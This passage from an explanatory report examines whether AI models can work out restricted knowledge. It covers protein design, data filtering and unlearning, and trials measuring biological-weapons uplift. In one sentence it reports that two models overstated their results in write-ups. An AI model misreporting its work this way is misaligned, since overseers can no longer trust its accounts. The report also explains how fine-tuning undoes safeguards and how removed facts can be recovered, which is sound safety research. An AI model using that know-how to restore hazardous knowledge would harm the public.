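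These results show that models have the general ability to reach conclusions that no source contains, but not that a model would succeed in any restricted field. A model can find and check a theorem entirely by computation, whereas a design for a physical object also depends on facts about the physical world, some of which may be unwritten or unknown.

### Proteins in the laboratory

Protein design is a better test of extrapolation, because no one can tell by reasoning alone whether a new protein will work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described experiments in which models designed small proteins to attach to five target proteins. For one target, the model first proposed how the two molecules might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and building blocks that would support the fit.

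Onava, a protein company, made and tested 322 of the designs. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of them (10.9%) attached to their target. A Japanese report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), gives 18 successes for one target and only one for another.

The 35 successes are fairly good evidence of extrapolation, but GPT-6.2 relied on specialised biology models to supply the amino-acid sequences for its three-dimensional designs and select which candidates to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a success rate of 19%, although the two figures come from separate experiments. Besides attaching to its target, a useful drug must avoid attaching to other things, remain stable, have the intended effect and be safe. OpenAI's experiments did not test for these further properties.

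Staying close to known molecules made the task much easier. When the models redesigned the binding loops of six existing antibody fragments, 128 of 182 new versions (70%) attached to the target. Of the 322 small proteins designed from scratch, 35 (11%) worked. Software had already discarded the candidates that looked least promising, but only laboratory tests could show which of the rest worked.

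### The Erdős announcement

A year earlier, OpenAI had publicised a set of mathematical discoveries that turned out to have been retrieved from existing sources. The mathematician Paul Erdős left 1,179 conjectures, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

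Bloom objected that Weil's post badly misrepresented what had happened. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. On Bloom's website, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the list changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. GPT-5 usefully found papers that a specialist had missed, but it only reported what they already contained.

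To an outside observer, this looked just like discovery, because the model correctly solved a problem that an expert considered open. The mistake was to treat one expert's list as a record of everything in print. A regulator could easily make the same mistake by taking a specialist's word that some piece of technical information was unpublished.

### Evidence about where an answer came from

The first step is to search the literature, which is easier now that models can find obscure papers. A single earlier paper containing the answer shows that it could have been retrieved but, as Swanson pointed out, no one can prove that a search found everything relevant. An unsuccessful search deserves more weight when more people would have noticed a solution. Specialists had been watching for a proof of VP ≠ VNP for decades, so one is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in a journal, whereas hardly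 anyone would have noticed a blog post about the factory's output.

A formal check cannot show whether a proof is new. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but it would also accept one copied from an old journal.

Training cut-off dates can rule out recall, because a model cannot have memorised a document that did not exist when its developer collected the training data. If researchers publish a solution in June, and a model whose data ends in January reaches the same solution without a search tool, it must have worked the solution out or found parts of it in earlier text. The dates are not conclusive on their own, because developers may add newer material during fine-tuning, and a search tool gives the model access to pages published after the cut-off.

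Testing AI systems on problems with unpublished solutions makes it much less likely that they found the answers in a source. First Proof, a test for AI systems, used research problems whose solutions had not yet appeared in print. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade one round, and that four AI systems together produced passing answers to seven of the ten problems. An unknown solution, or something close to one, could still have existed elsewhere.

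Searching the training data is the most direct test, but usually only the developer can do it. The Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute over what the training data contained. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related problems and had put their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes his statement that he was told the model did not look up user data, and that when he asked again about training, "I did not get an answer".

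OpenAI first said publicly that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, according to Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026). Awan reports that the company later said Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Those two months include the pair's breakthrough on 15 August, but not most of their earlier work. There is no evidence that the model used their drafts, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word. A model that repeated a private draft would be retrieving information that was never public.

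Even a developer with full access may miss a source, because a search for matching words can overlook a paraphrase, a translation or the same argument in different notation. To be completely certain, researchers have to invent the facts themselves, as in the experiments with Russ and Hay, but such a test does not closely resemble real research.

### Slow checks and missing measurements

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, used a cut-off date to test whether models could make discoveries in AI research. They asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had not seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable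 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human technique, so their scores may reflect recall rather than discovery.

This failure is notable because a computer can check the answers, though much less conveniently than in mathematics. Each check requires training a model, which takes time and money, and a better score may be due to chance. A model's account of its results can also be wrong or too favourable, whereas Lean either accepts or rejects a proof. The test is weak evidence about what the newest systems can do, because it used only one human technique for comparison, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are both older than the models used for the November theorems.

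Restricted subjects vary in how easily a model can check its answers. A model can test software by running it and a calculation by repeating it, so in some areas the loop could work nearly as well as it does in mathematics. Researchers have to test directly whether it does for export-controlled subjects. A new material or device is harder to check, because someone has to make it and measure what it does. The factory estimate has a mild version of this problem. The water and lorry figures agree on 90 units, but both could be out of date, and only someone who counted the units would know.

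Hands-on skill is harder still to obtain from text. An experienced technician may know how a mixture should look or when a machine sounds wrong without having written it down. A model can't look up such knowledge, and it may not detect that an instruction is incomplete. Trials with human participants can measure how much a model helps people despite these gaps. About eight of GPT-6.2's protein designs failed for every one that worked, and a user without a laboratory could not have told which were which.

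## Whether removed knowledge can be worked out again

A model with search tools and written reasoning can reach conclusions that no source contains, so a developer worried about a dangerous subject may want a model that knows nothing about it. Data filtering removes documents or passages on the subject before training. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer holds or gives certain knowledge. Either method can leave a model unable to state a fact when asked, but it is much harder to ensure that the model cannot work the fact out from everything else it knows.

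### A filter for hazardous biology

Several large developers say they filter harmful content out of their training data, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted in *Deep Ignorance* that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran its own experiment openly. It trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. It trained one model on the unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions.

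The full filter has two stages. The first searches each document for keywords that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data. About 92% pass at this stage, which reduces the computation needed. Because terms like "pathogen" also appear in ordinary medical writing, the second stage uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that each remaining document contains the unwanted material, and the filter discards documents above a set threshold. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

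The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. This method is crude, since *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the biology filter catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

To find out what the models knew without handling real weapons information, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones. A model can score higher on such tests than its knowledge warrants, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test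 of 1,076 questions, they scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives.

On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but another safeguard, circuit breaking, lowered scores even more. Circuit breaking is applied after training and scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject. Filtering caused no noticeable loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* says the team was surprised that removing about a tenth of the data did so little harm, and concludes that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

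Knowledge removed from an open-weight model also has to stay removed after other people modify the model. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. They report that these models withstood over ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, but made no difference to the filtered models.

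They accept that running 10,000 training steps is not much harder for anyone who can run a hundred. They think the bigger obstacle may be getting good text to train on, since the WMDP data sets cost more than $200,000 to make. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the filtered model resists tampering, because its advantage could disappear or even reverse in their own, shorter tests of the same released models.

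Filtering did not stop models from using the missing information when someone supplied it. The researchers produced 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on the subject, and both filtered and unfiltered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking did prevent models from using the supplied information, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack in the study.

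The same problem arises with pages that a model finds through a search tool, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could read those pages without the model, which limits how much the model adds. They also suggest that a developer that keeps its model's weights private could make use of this weakness by storing sensitive documents in a separate database and opening it only to trusted users.

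### Filtering passages, or part of the network

Removing whole documents from the training data misses sensitive passages in otherwise harmless documents. GPT-2's developers trained it on English web pages, but it picked up some basic French from phrases quoted on those pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use this case to argue for filtering individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

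A classifier marks the medical tokens in each document. Training then either ignores the marked tokens when adjusting the weights or replaces them with blanks so that the model never sees them. To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model trained with blanks, it was about 1/7,000 of what the filtered model had used. With whole-document filtering, it was about 1/30.

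The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Their performance in biology fell only slightly. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a much larger model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses or from a few examples in its prompt. The filter will miss some passages, since their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens.

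Shilov and colleagues designed a method called knowledge localisation to cope with such labelling mistakes. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and let text labelled as covering that subject adjust only the reserved part. Text on the subject that was missed in labelling still tends to adjust the reserved part, because the network already handles the subject there. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

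They tested this by removing Spanish from a small bilingual model. In one run, the labelling missed 144 million tokens of Spanish, but after the deletion the model was only about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the amount missed.

They then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore the lost knowledge, compared with 50 after a standard unlearning method. A strict filter took as many steps to undo, but it also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Localisation kept more of those subjects and needed about 5% or 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability. These results measure how well a model predicts text about biology, which may not show what it can do with the subject.

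### The rebuilding objection

When O'Brien summarised the results in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a commenter objected that a model might rebuild the missing knowledge. A filter removes explicit descriptions of a dangerous technology, but the remaining text covers general physics and chemistry, engineering principles and experimental results. It also includes news stories and novels that mention the technology in passing. A capable model could combine this information, since people invented every existing technology without first reading about it. On this view, a developer could prevent rebuilding only by removing much of general science or by weakening the model's reasoning, and either would ruin the model for legitimate work.

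The objection assumes that models can do a demanding form of out-of-context reasoning. The filtering experiments provide some evidence against this assumption. The filtered models were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, including a good deal of science, but did no better than chance on the second biology test. If the remaining traces were easy to piece together, the models should have scored at least somewhat above chance.

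O'Brien and colleagues explain this by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Scientific knowledge is precise, and a model learns it from a small share of its training documents. Using toxic language is a propensity that a model can pick up almost anywhere, which may be why other teams found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer.

This is a good reply for small models, but it provides little evidence about the most capable ones. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the original WMDP-Bio questions, and they report that their models were weaker than other open-weight models of similar size. They did not train the models to follow instructions, and the tests did not allow written reasoning. Small models that have to answer immediately also did worst at combining separately learned facts. The objection is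 about models that can reason at length, try several approaches and check their work.

The questions are also a poor test of whether a model can work out removed knowledge. Some are about the results of a particular experiment, which nobody could deduce from general principles, so a wrong answer shows only that the model wasn't trained on the paper. Scores can also change for reasons largely unrelated to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology, expecting this to suppress the real knowledge further, but the filtered models' scores often rose. They suspect that the biological-sounding text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

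The crudeness of the keyword filter may also have helped, because a filter that removes many harmless documents about related biology probably removes clues along with the facts. A more precise filter would preserve more legitimate knowledge, but it would also leave more clues that a capable model could use to work out the removed facts.

The commenter who raised this objection offered no experiment and allowed that models of the time might be too weak to work out removed knowledge. The people who first developed dangerous technologies also had laboratories to measure what they couldn't calculate. Rebuilding knowledge is therefore more plausible when it can be calculated from well-known science than when it depends on experiments or practical skill. A better test would give a large filtered model time to reason in writing and ask it questions whose answers do follow from the science it kept.

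### What perfect filtering would guarantee

Even a filter that never made a mistake would not settle the matter. Rosati and colleagues describe the safe documents as D_S, the harmful ones as D_H and the trained weights as Θ. The mutual information I(D_H; Θ) measures how much the weights reveal about the harmful documents. If the filter removes all of these documents, training uses only D_S. Provided that D_S and everything else that goes into training are independent of D_H, it follows that

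I(D_H; Θ) = 0.

This doesn't guarantee that the model lacks the harmful knowledge. Suppose a teacher draws 20 sums at random for an arithmetic exam, and a developer keeps the exam paper out of a model's training data. Training would go the same way whichever sums the teacher had drawn, so the weights contain no information about the exam. But the model would still pass if it had learned arithmetic from other books.

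Rosati and colleagues also argue that, after filtering, safe data can support a harmful task even when the weights are completely independent of the excluded documents. They present this as a limit on what a developer can certify and accept that filtering may still be useful. The result confirms part of the rebuilding objection, because even a complete filter does not by itself rule out rebuilding the removed knowledge. It doesn't show that general science is enough for any particular dangerous task.

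Assuming independence also overstates how well the filter works. Real documents cite, summarise and dispute one another, so the documents a developer keeps usually contain some information about the ones it removed.

### Which other facts have to go

Arguments about general science are hard to settle because nobody can list everything that a model might use. With a small set of facts and explicit rules, researchers can work out exactly what a model would have to forget. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call this deep unlearning. Let K be the set of facts that a model knows, R a set of rules for deducing facts from one another, and U the facts that an unlearning method removes. The closure Ω(K∖U, R) contains every remaining fact and everything that the rules allow someone to deduce from them. The method has deeply unlearned a fact k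 only if

k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R).

In their example, a developer wants to remove from a model the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. Deleting that sentence is not enough if the model still contains the information that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. If it also contains the information about who Wyatt's mother is and that he has a sister called Nora, there are three ways to recover the deleted fact.

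| What the model still knows | Why the deleted fact follows | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Wyatt's mother is Camila | It is the same relationship from the other side | Deleting this fact |
| Camila's husband is Xavier, and Wyatt's father is Xavier | Her husband's child is her child | Deleting either fact |
| Wyatt's sister is Nora, and Nora's mother is Camila | Siblings have the same mother | Deleting either fact |

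To hide one fact about Camila, the developer has to delete at least three others. This might remove the identities of Wyatt's mother, father and sister from the model, although nobody objected to its containing his father's or his sister's. The choices about what to delete also depend on one another. If the model still contains the fact that Xavier is Nora's father, it can deduce that he is Wyatt's father too, unless the developer has deleted the link between Wyatt and Nora. In the factory example, the developer would have to delete one of the published figures behind each estimate.

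Wu and colleagues built a data set of 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deducing relationships. Deeply unlearning a fact, so that it can't be deduced from what the model still knows, could mean removing more than ten facts. They trained four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on the data and tested four unlearning methods on 55 of the relationships, one at a time.

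They scored each attempt on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share the method removed of a minimal set, which is a group of facts whose removal makes the target impossible to deduce, with no unnecessary deletions. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept. No method reached 0.8 on both scores with any of the models. The best accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, so the model lost nearly a quarter of its other facts to forget one. Removing only the target fact did little damage to the model's other knowledge, so a superficial test can make unlearning look successful.

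Fixed rules can't capture everything people infer. The rule about a husband's child fails if Camila is Wyatt's stepmother. In other cases the evidence only makes a conclusion likely. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who attends board meetings and signs executive decisions, and is therefore probably the company's chief executive. It also describes a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters.

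Wei and colleagues collected the related facts that remained in a model after unlearning and used a stronger model to rate how well they supported the fact meant to be removed. They found that the usual tests overestimate how much knowledge unlearning removes. Even related facts in which the model had low confidence could make the removed fact recoverable.

### Cutting the chains

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (September 2026), Wang, Niu and colleagues tried to reduce the drawbacks of deep unlearning. They used two much larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, and facts about characters in the Harry Potter books. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that Arthur is the father of both, and could work out the forgotten fact from that.

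For each of 100 target facts, the researchers searched the model's knowledge for chains of facts that lead to the target and discarded those that didn't really support it. They weighted each fact by the model's confidence in it, then calculated a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight that, if deleted, would break every chain they had found. This weighting meant that the cut tended to include facts in which the model had low confidence.

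They compared the cut with deleting only the targets and with deleting every supporting fact they had found. The table gives results for one of their five unlearning methods, which also trains the model on facts it should keep. In the columns on chains, 0 means the supporting facts are as secure as before and 1 means every chain has broken. The other columns show how many nearby facts the model still answered the same way.

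| Facts removed | Qwen: chains broken | Qwen: nearby facts kept | Gemma: chains broken | Gemma: nearby facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

On Qwen, the minimum cut gave most of the benefit of deleting everything and did much less damage. The cut worked best with this method; with the other four, Qwen kept only about 75% to 78% of nearby facts. On Gemma, the cut preserved far more than full deletion but left many of the chains usable. Full deletion by two of the other methods caused Gemma to lose all the nearby facts and score zero on a test of general reasoning.

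None of these results meets the strict definition of deep unlearning. The score for broken chains is an average, so some chains may remain intact, and a single one may be enough to recover a fact. The researchers can also only cut the chains they find. On Gemma, their search found 1,376 valid chains, while a reference map of facts from the books yielded 2,794.

The method also became less effective as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score across the five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search may have missed more of the chains behind the additional targets.

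A hazardous subject would involve far more than 200 facts, and many of the supporting facts would belong to ordinary physics, chemistry or biology. Cutting every chain could therefore damage a model's knowledge of general science, as the rebuilding objection predicts. Filtering by subject removes many supporting facts along with the targets, so nobody has to find the chains, but nobody then knows which ones remain. Checking a model's answers one at a time can also miss restricted content, because several permitted answers can together reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

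## What a model adds to an internet search

People commonly defend answers built from public material by arguing that they do no extra harm, because anyone who wanted the information could have found it without a model. This is often true for simple retrieval. If the first page of search results already explains something, a model that paraphrases the explanation saves its user a few minutes at most, and refusing mainly inconveniences people with ordinary reasons for asking.

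The defence is weaker for synthesis, because someone with access to the sources still has to work out the answer. The factory's competitors could read all three documents, but they had to see that the documents belonged together and avoid bad information. If a forum post had wrongly given 4 litres per unit instead of 40, a competitor who believed it would have estimated output at 1,000 units a day.

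In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue that models can do more than repeat public information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, because they may reduce the time, skill and judgement a non-expert needs to turn scattered facts into a coherent plan.

On this view, people usually lack the ability or patience to find, select, combine and correct information, not the information itself, and a model can do that work for them with little effort on their part. How much this matters depends on the task and on who is attempting it, so the dispute is largely empirical. Researchers have tried to settle it by giving similar people the same task with and without a model.

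### Differences, ratios and baselines

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with a stated baseline, usually the internet alone. If a share p₀ of people succeed with the baseline and a share p₁ succeed with a model, researchers can report the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁ / p₀. Some instead report an odds ratio, which is the odds of success with the model divided by the odds with the baseline. The odds are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail, or p / (1 − p).

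These measures can give very different impressions of the same results. The table shows two imaginary tasks, each attempted by 1,000 people with a model and 1,000 without.

| Task | Succeed with the internet alone | Succeed with a model | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10 | 30 | 2 points | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Easier | 500 | 800 | 30 points | 1.6 | 4.0 |

A headline that the model tripled people's chances on the hard task would be true, even though 970 out of 1,000 still failed. On the easier task, the model helped 300 more people succeed, but the success rate was only 1.6 times as high. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare and much larger when success is common, so readers who confuse the two will overestimate the effect. Which measure matters most depends on the task. Twenty extra successes could be worse than 300 if each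 of the 20 might kill thousands of people.

The choice of baseline also affects the result. Most trials compare a model with the internet as it was before AI, so researchers block the AI summaries in search results. This isolates what AI adds, but it is an increasingly artificial way to search. A developer could instead compare its new model with those already available, which would usually make the new one look less important. If each of five successive models raised the success rate by 3 points, every developer could say that its model had added little, though together they had added 15 points. Developers' safety frameworks set some of their thresholds by comparisons of this kind, and California's frontier AI law compares a model's output with other public sources.

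### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Active Site, a research organisation, ran the trial over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use it with the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

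The five tasks resembled steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and chose tasks that did not together form a complete working process. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out a method and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The network blocked AI tools for the internet group, and no participant could email or message anyone for help. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

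The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time.

| Task | Internet alone (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Difference in success rate | Ratio |
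|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 59 | 63 | +4.2 points | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 42 | 53 | +13.6 points | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 14 | 12 | −2.8 points | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 9 | 14 | +6.3 points | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | +3.8 points | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Its lead was largest in absolute terms for growing cells and largest as a ratio for measuring RNA, where only three more people succeeded with models than without.

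The best evidence of a benefit comes from the cell task (P = 0.059). People with models finished it about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. Excluding people who dropped out weakens this comparison because it can upset the balance that random assignment creates. The researchers also did not adjust for testing several tasks.

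Models seem to have helped people start the tasks, though often not finish them. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the group with models had a larger share of people reach the step than the group without them.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. So few participants completed them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

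The researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis designed after the trial. It treats the tasks as related, so the estimate for each one draws on the others, and it accounts for differences in participants' ability. For a typical task, the researchers estimated that people with models succeed 1.42 times as often as people without them. Given the assumptions of the analysis, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that models help at all. A ratio of 1.42 would add about 3 percentage points to a success rate of 6.6% and about 23 to a rate of 55%.

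These results surprised many specialists. In a companion survey, experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. They had reason to expect a large effect, since OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' forecasts of biological risk converged after they saw the trial's results and one another's predictions.

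### Manual skill or bad advice

One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people rarely write down. Participants' views fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second week and the last, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

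But some of the failures had little to do with manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, draws on the participants' conversations with models and their laboratory notebooks. It looks closely at the DNA task, in which participants had to work out, before any practical work, which of the supplied pieces of DNA to join and how. This can be done entirely at a computer, so models should have been good at it.

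Many of the 60 people who requested materials asked for several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks show that 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 (41%) completed the task. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen the right materials, so it looked as though most had failed at the laboratory bench.

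Even with better advice, the other 31 might not have done as well as the people who chose correctly, because those people may also have been better at the practical work. Still, the reanalysis makes it hard to attribute the trial's result to manual skill alone. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Repeating the trial with newer models could therefore show more uplift.

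*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, that gave a more positive result. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

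The researchers' observations of participants are the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could handle speech and video, which often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The version used in the trial seemed to avoid this problem, but participants said that reading its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish between helping someone describe a procedure and helping them carry it out, and argue that skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person.

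### Questions and plans

Models help novices much more when the work can be done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on eight sets of difficult biology questions and exercises. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and access to several models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer exercises, with time limits of up to 13 hours, under one condition or the other.

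Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe people with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is about 3.4. The effect is large, and people with models did better on seven of the eight sets, but they still got most of the questions wrong. They were also overconfident. When they said they were completely confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models.

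Experts had attempted four of the question sets without AI, and novices with models beat them on three. On one virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%. The comparison may overstate how well the novices did against experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. It also doesn't show that a novice with a model can replace an expert, because experts do much more than answer test questions.

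One of the eight sets, a long design exercise, provides unusually direct evidence about the argument that everything is already on the internet. The researchers gave every participant the scientific paper they needed. People with models scored 53.4% and people without them 58.2%, a difference that is not statistically significant. This is what one would expect if models help mainly by finding and selecting the right sources, because the researchers had already done that. The evidence is only suggestive, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants and some models refused to help.

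Models also seem to help people correct mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used language models to analyse participants' written responses and found that corrections of major errors were 37 percentage points more common among people with access to models. The confidence interval is very wide, from 6 to 67 points. Access to models did not significantly change how often participants did their own research.

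Gupta and colleagues tested planning instead of question answering. They recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for fictional attacks in four fields, using either ordinary internet search or a not-yet-released frontier model. Some participants used the model from the start, while others wrote a plan without it and then revised that plan with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range, for both new and revised plans.

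By this standard, the model provided material uplift in one of the four fields. The developer, Amazon, then changed the model's training and its content filter, and the model no longer met the threshold in a second test. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores reflect experts' opinions of what would work.

The model's instructions were often good even where it provided no material uplift. Experts judged the instructions to be at expert level or better for 19% to 69% of the plans, depending on the field. A high-quality answer alone is therefore poor evidence of uplift, because people using a search engine may do about as well without the model. The results for three of the four fields give some support to the defence that the information was already available, at least for that model and those non-experts.

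Earlier planning studies found that models had little effect. Gupta and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND study in which 15 small teams planned biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using models from the summer of 2023. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Models have improved so much since then that the result is now mainly of historical interest.

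### Why the trials disagree

Both studies used models from around the middle of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models don't explain why Zhang and colleagues found more uplift than Hong and colleagues. Safeguards don't explain the difference either. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Zhang and colleagues used models with safeguards, but 89.6% of participants with access to the models did not indicate any trouble getting past the safeguards.

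The difference in tasks is a better explanation. A participant can copy the answer to a written question straight from a model. In a laboratory, the participant also has to handle the equipment correctly, notice when something looks wrong and describe it well enough for the model to help. A mistake may not show until much later and can ruin everything that follows. In their review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude that uplift is real but mostly affects digital work. They warn against directly comparing figures from such different kinds of study.

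How well people use the models matters too. In the laboratory trial, 40% of people with models never uploaded a picture, though a picture could have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But using models more doesn't seem to be enough, since neither the number of pictures people uploaded nor how much they used the models predicted success in growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which questions to ask or when an answer is wrong.

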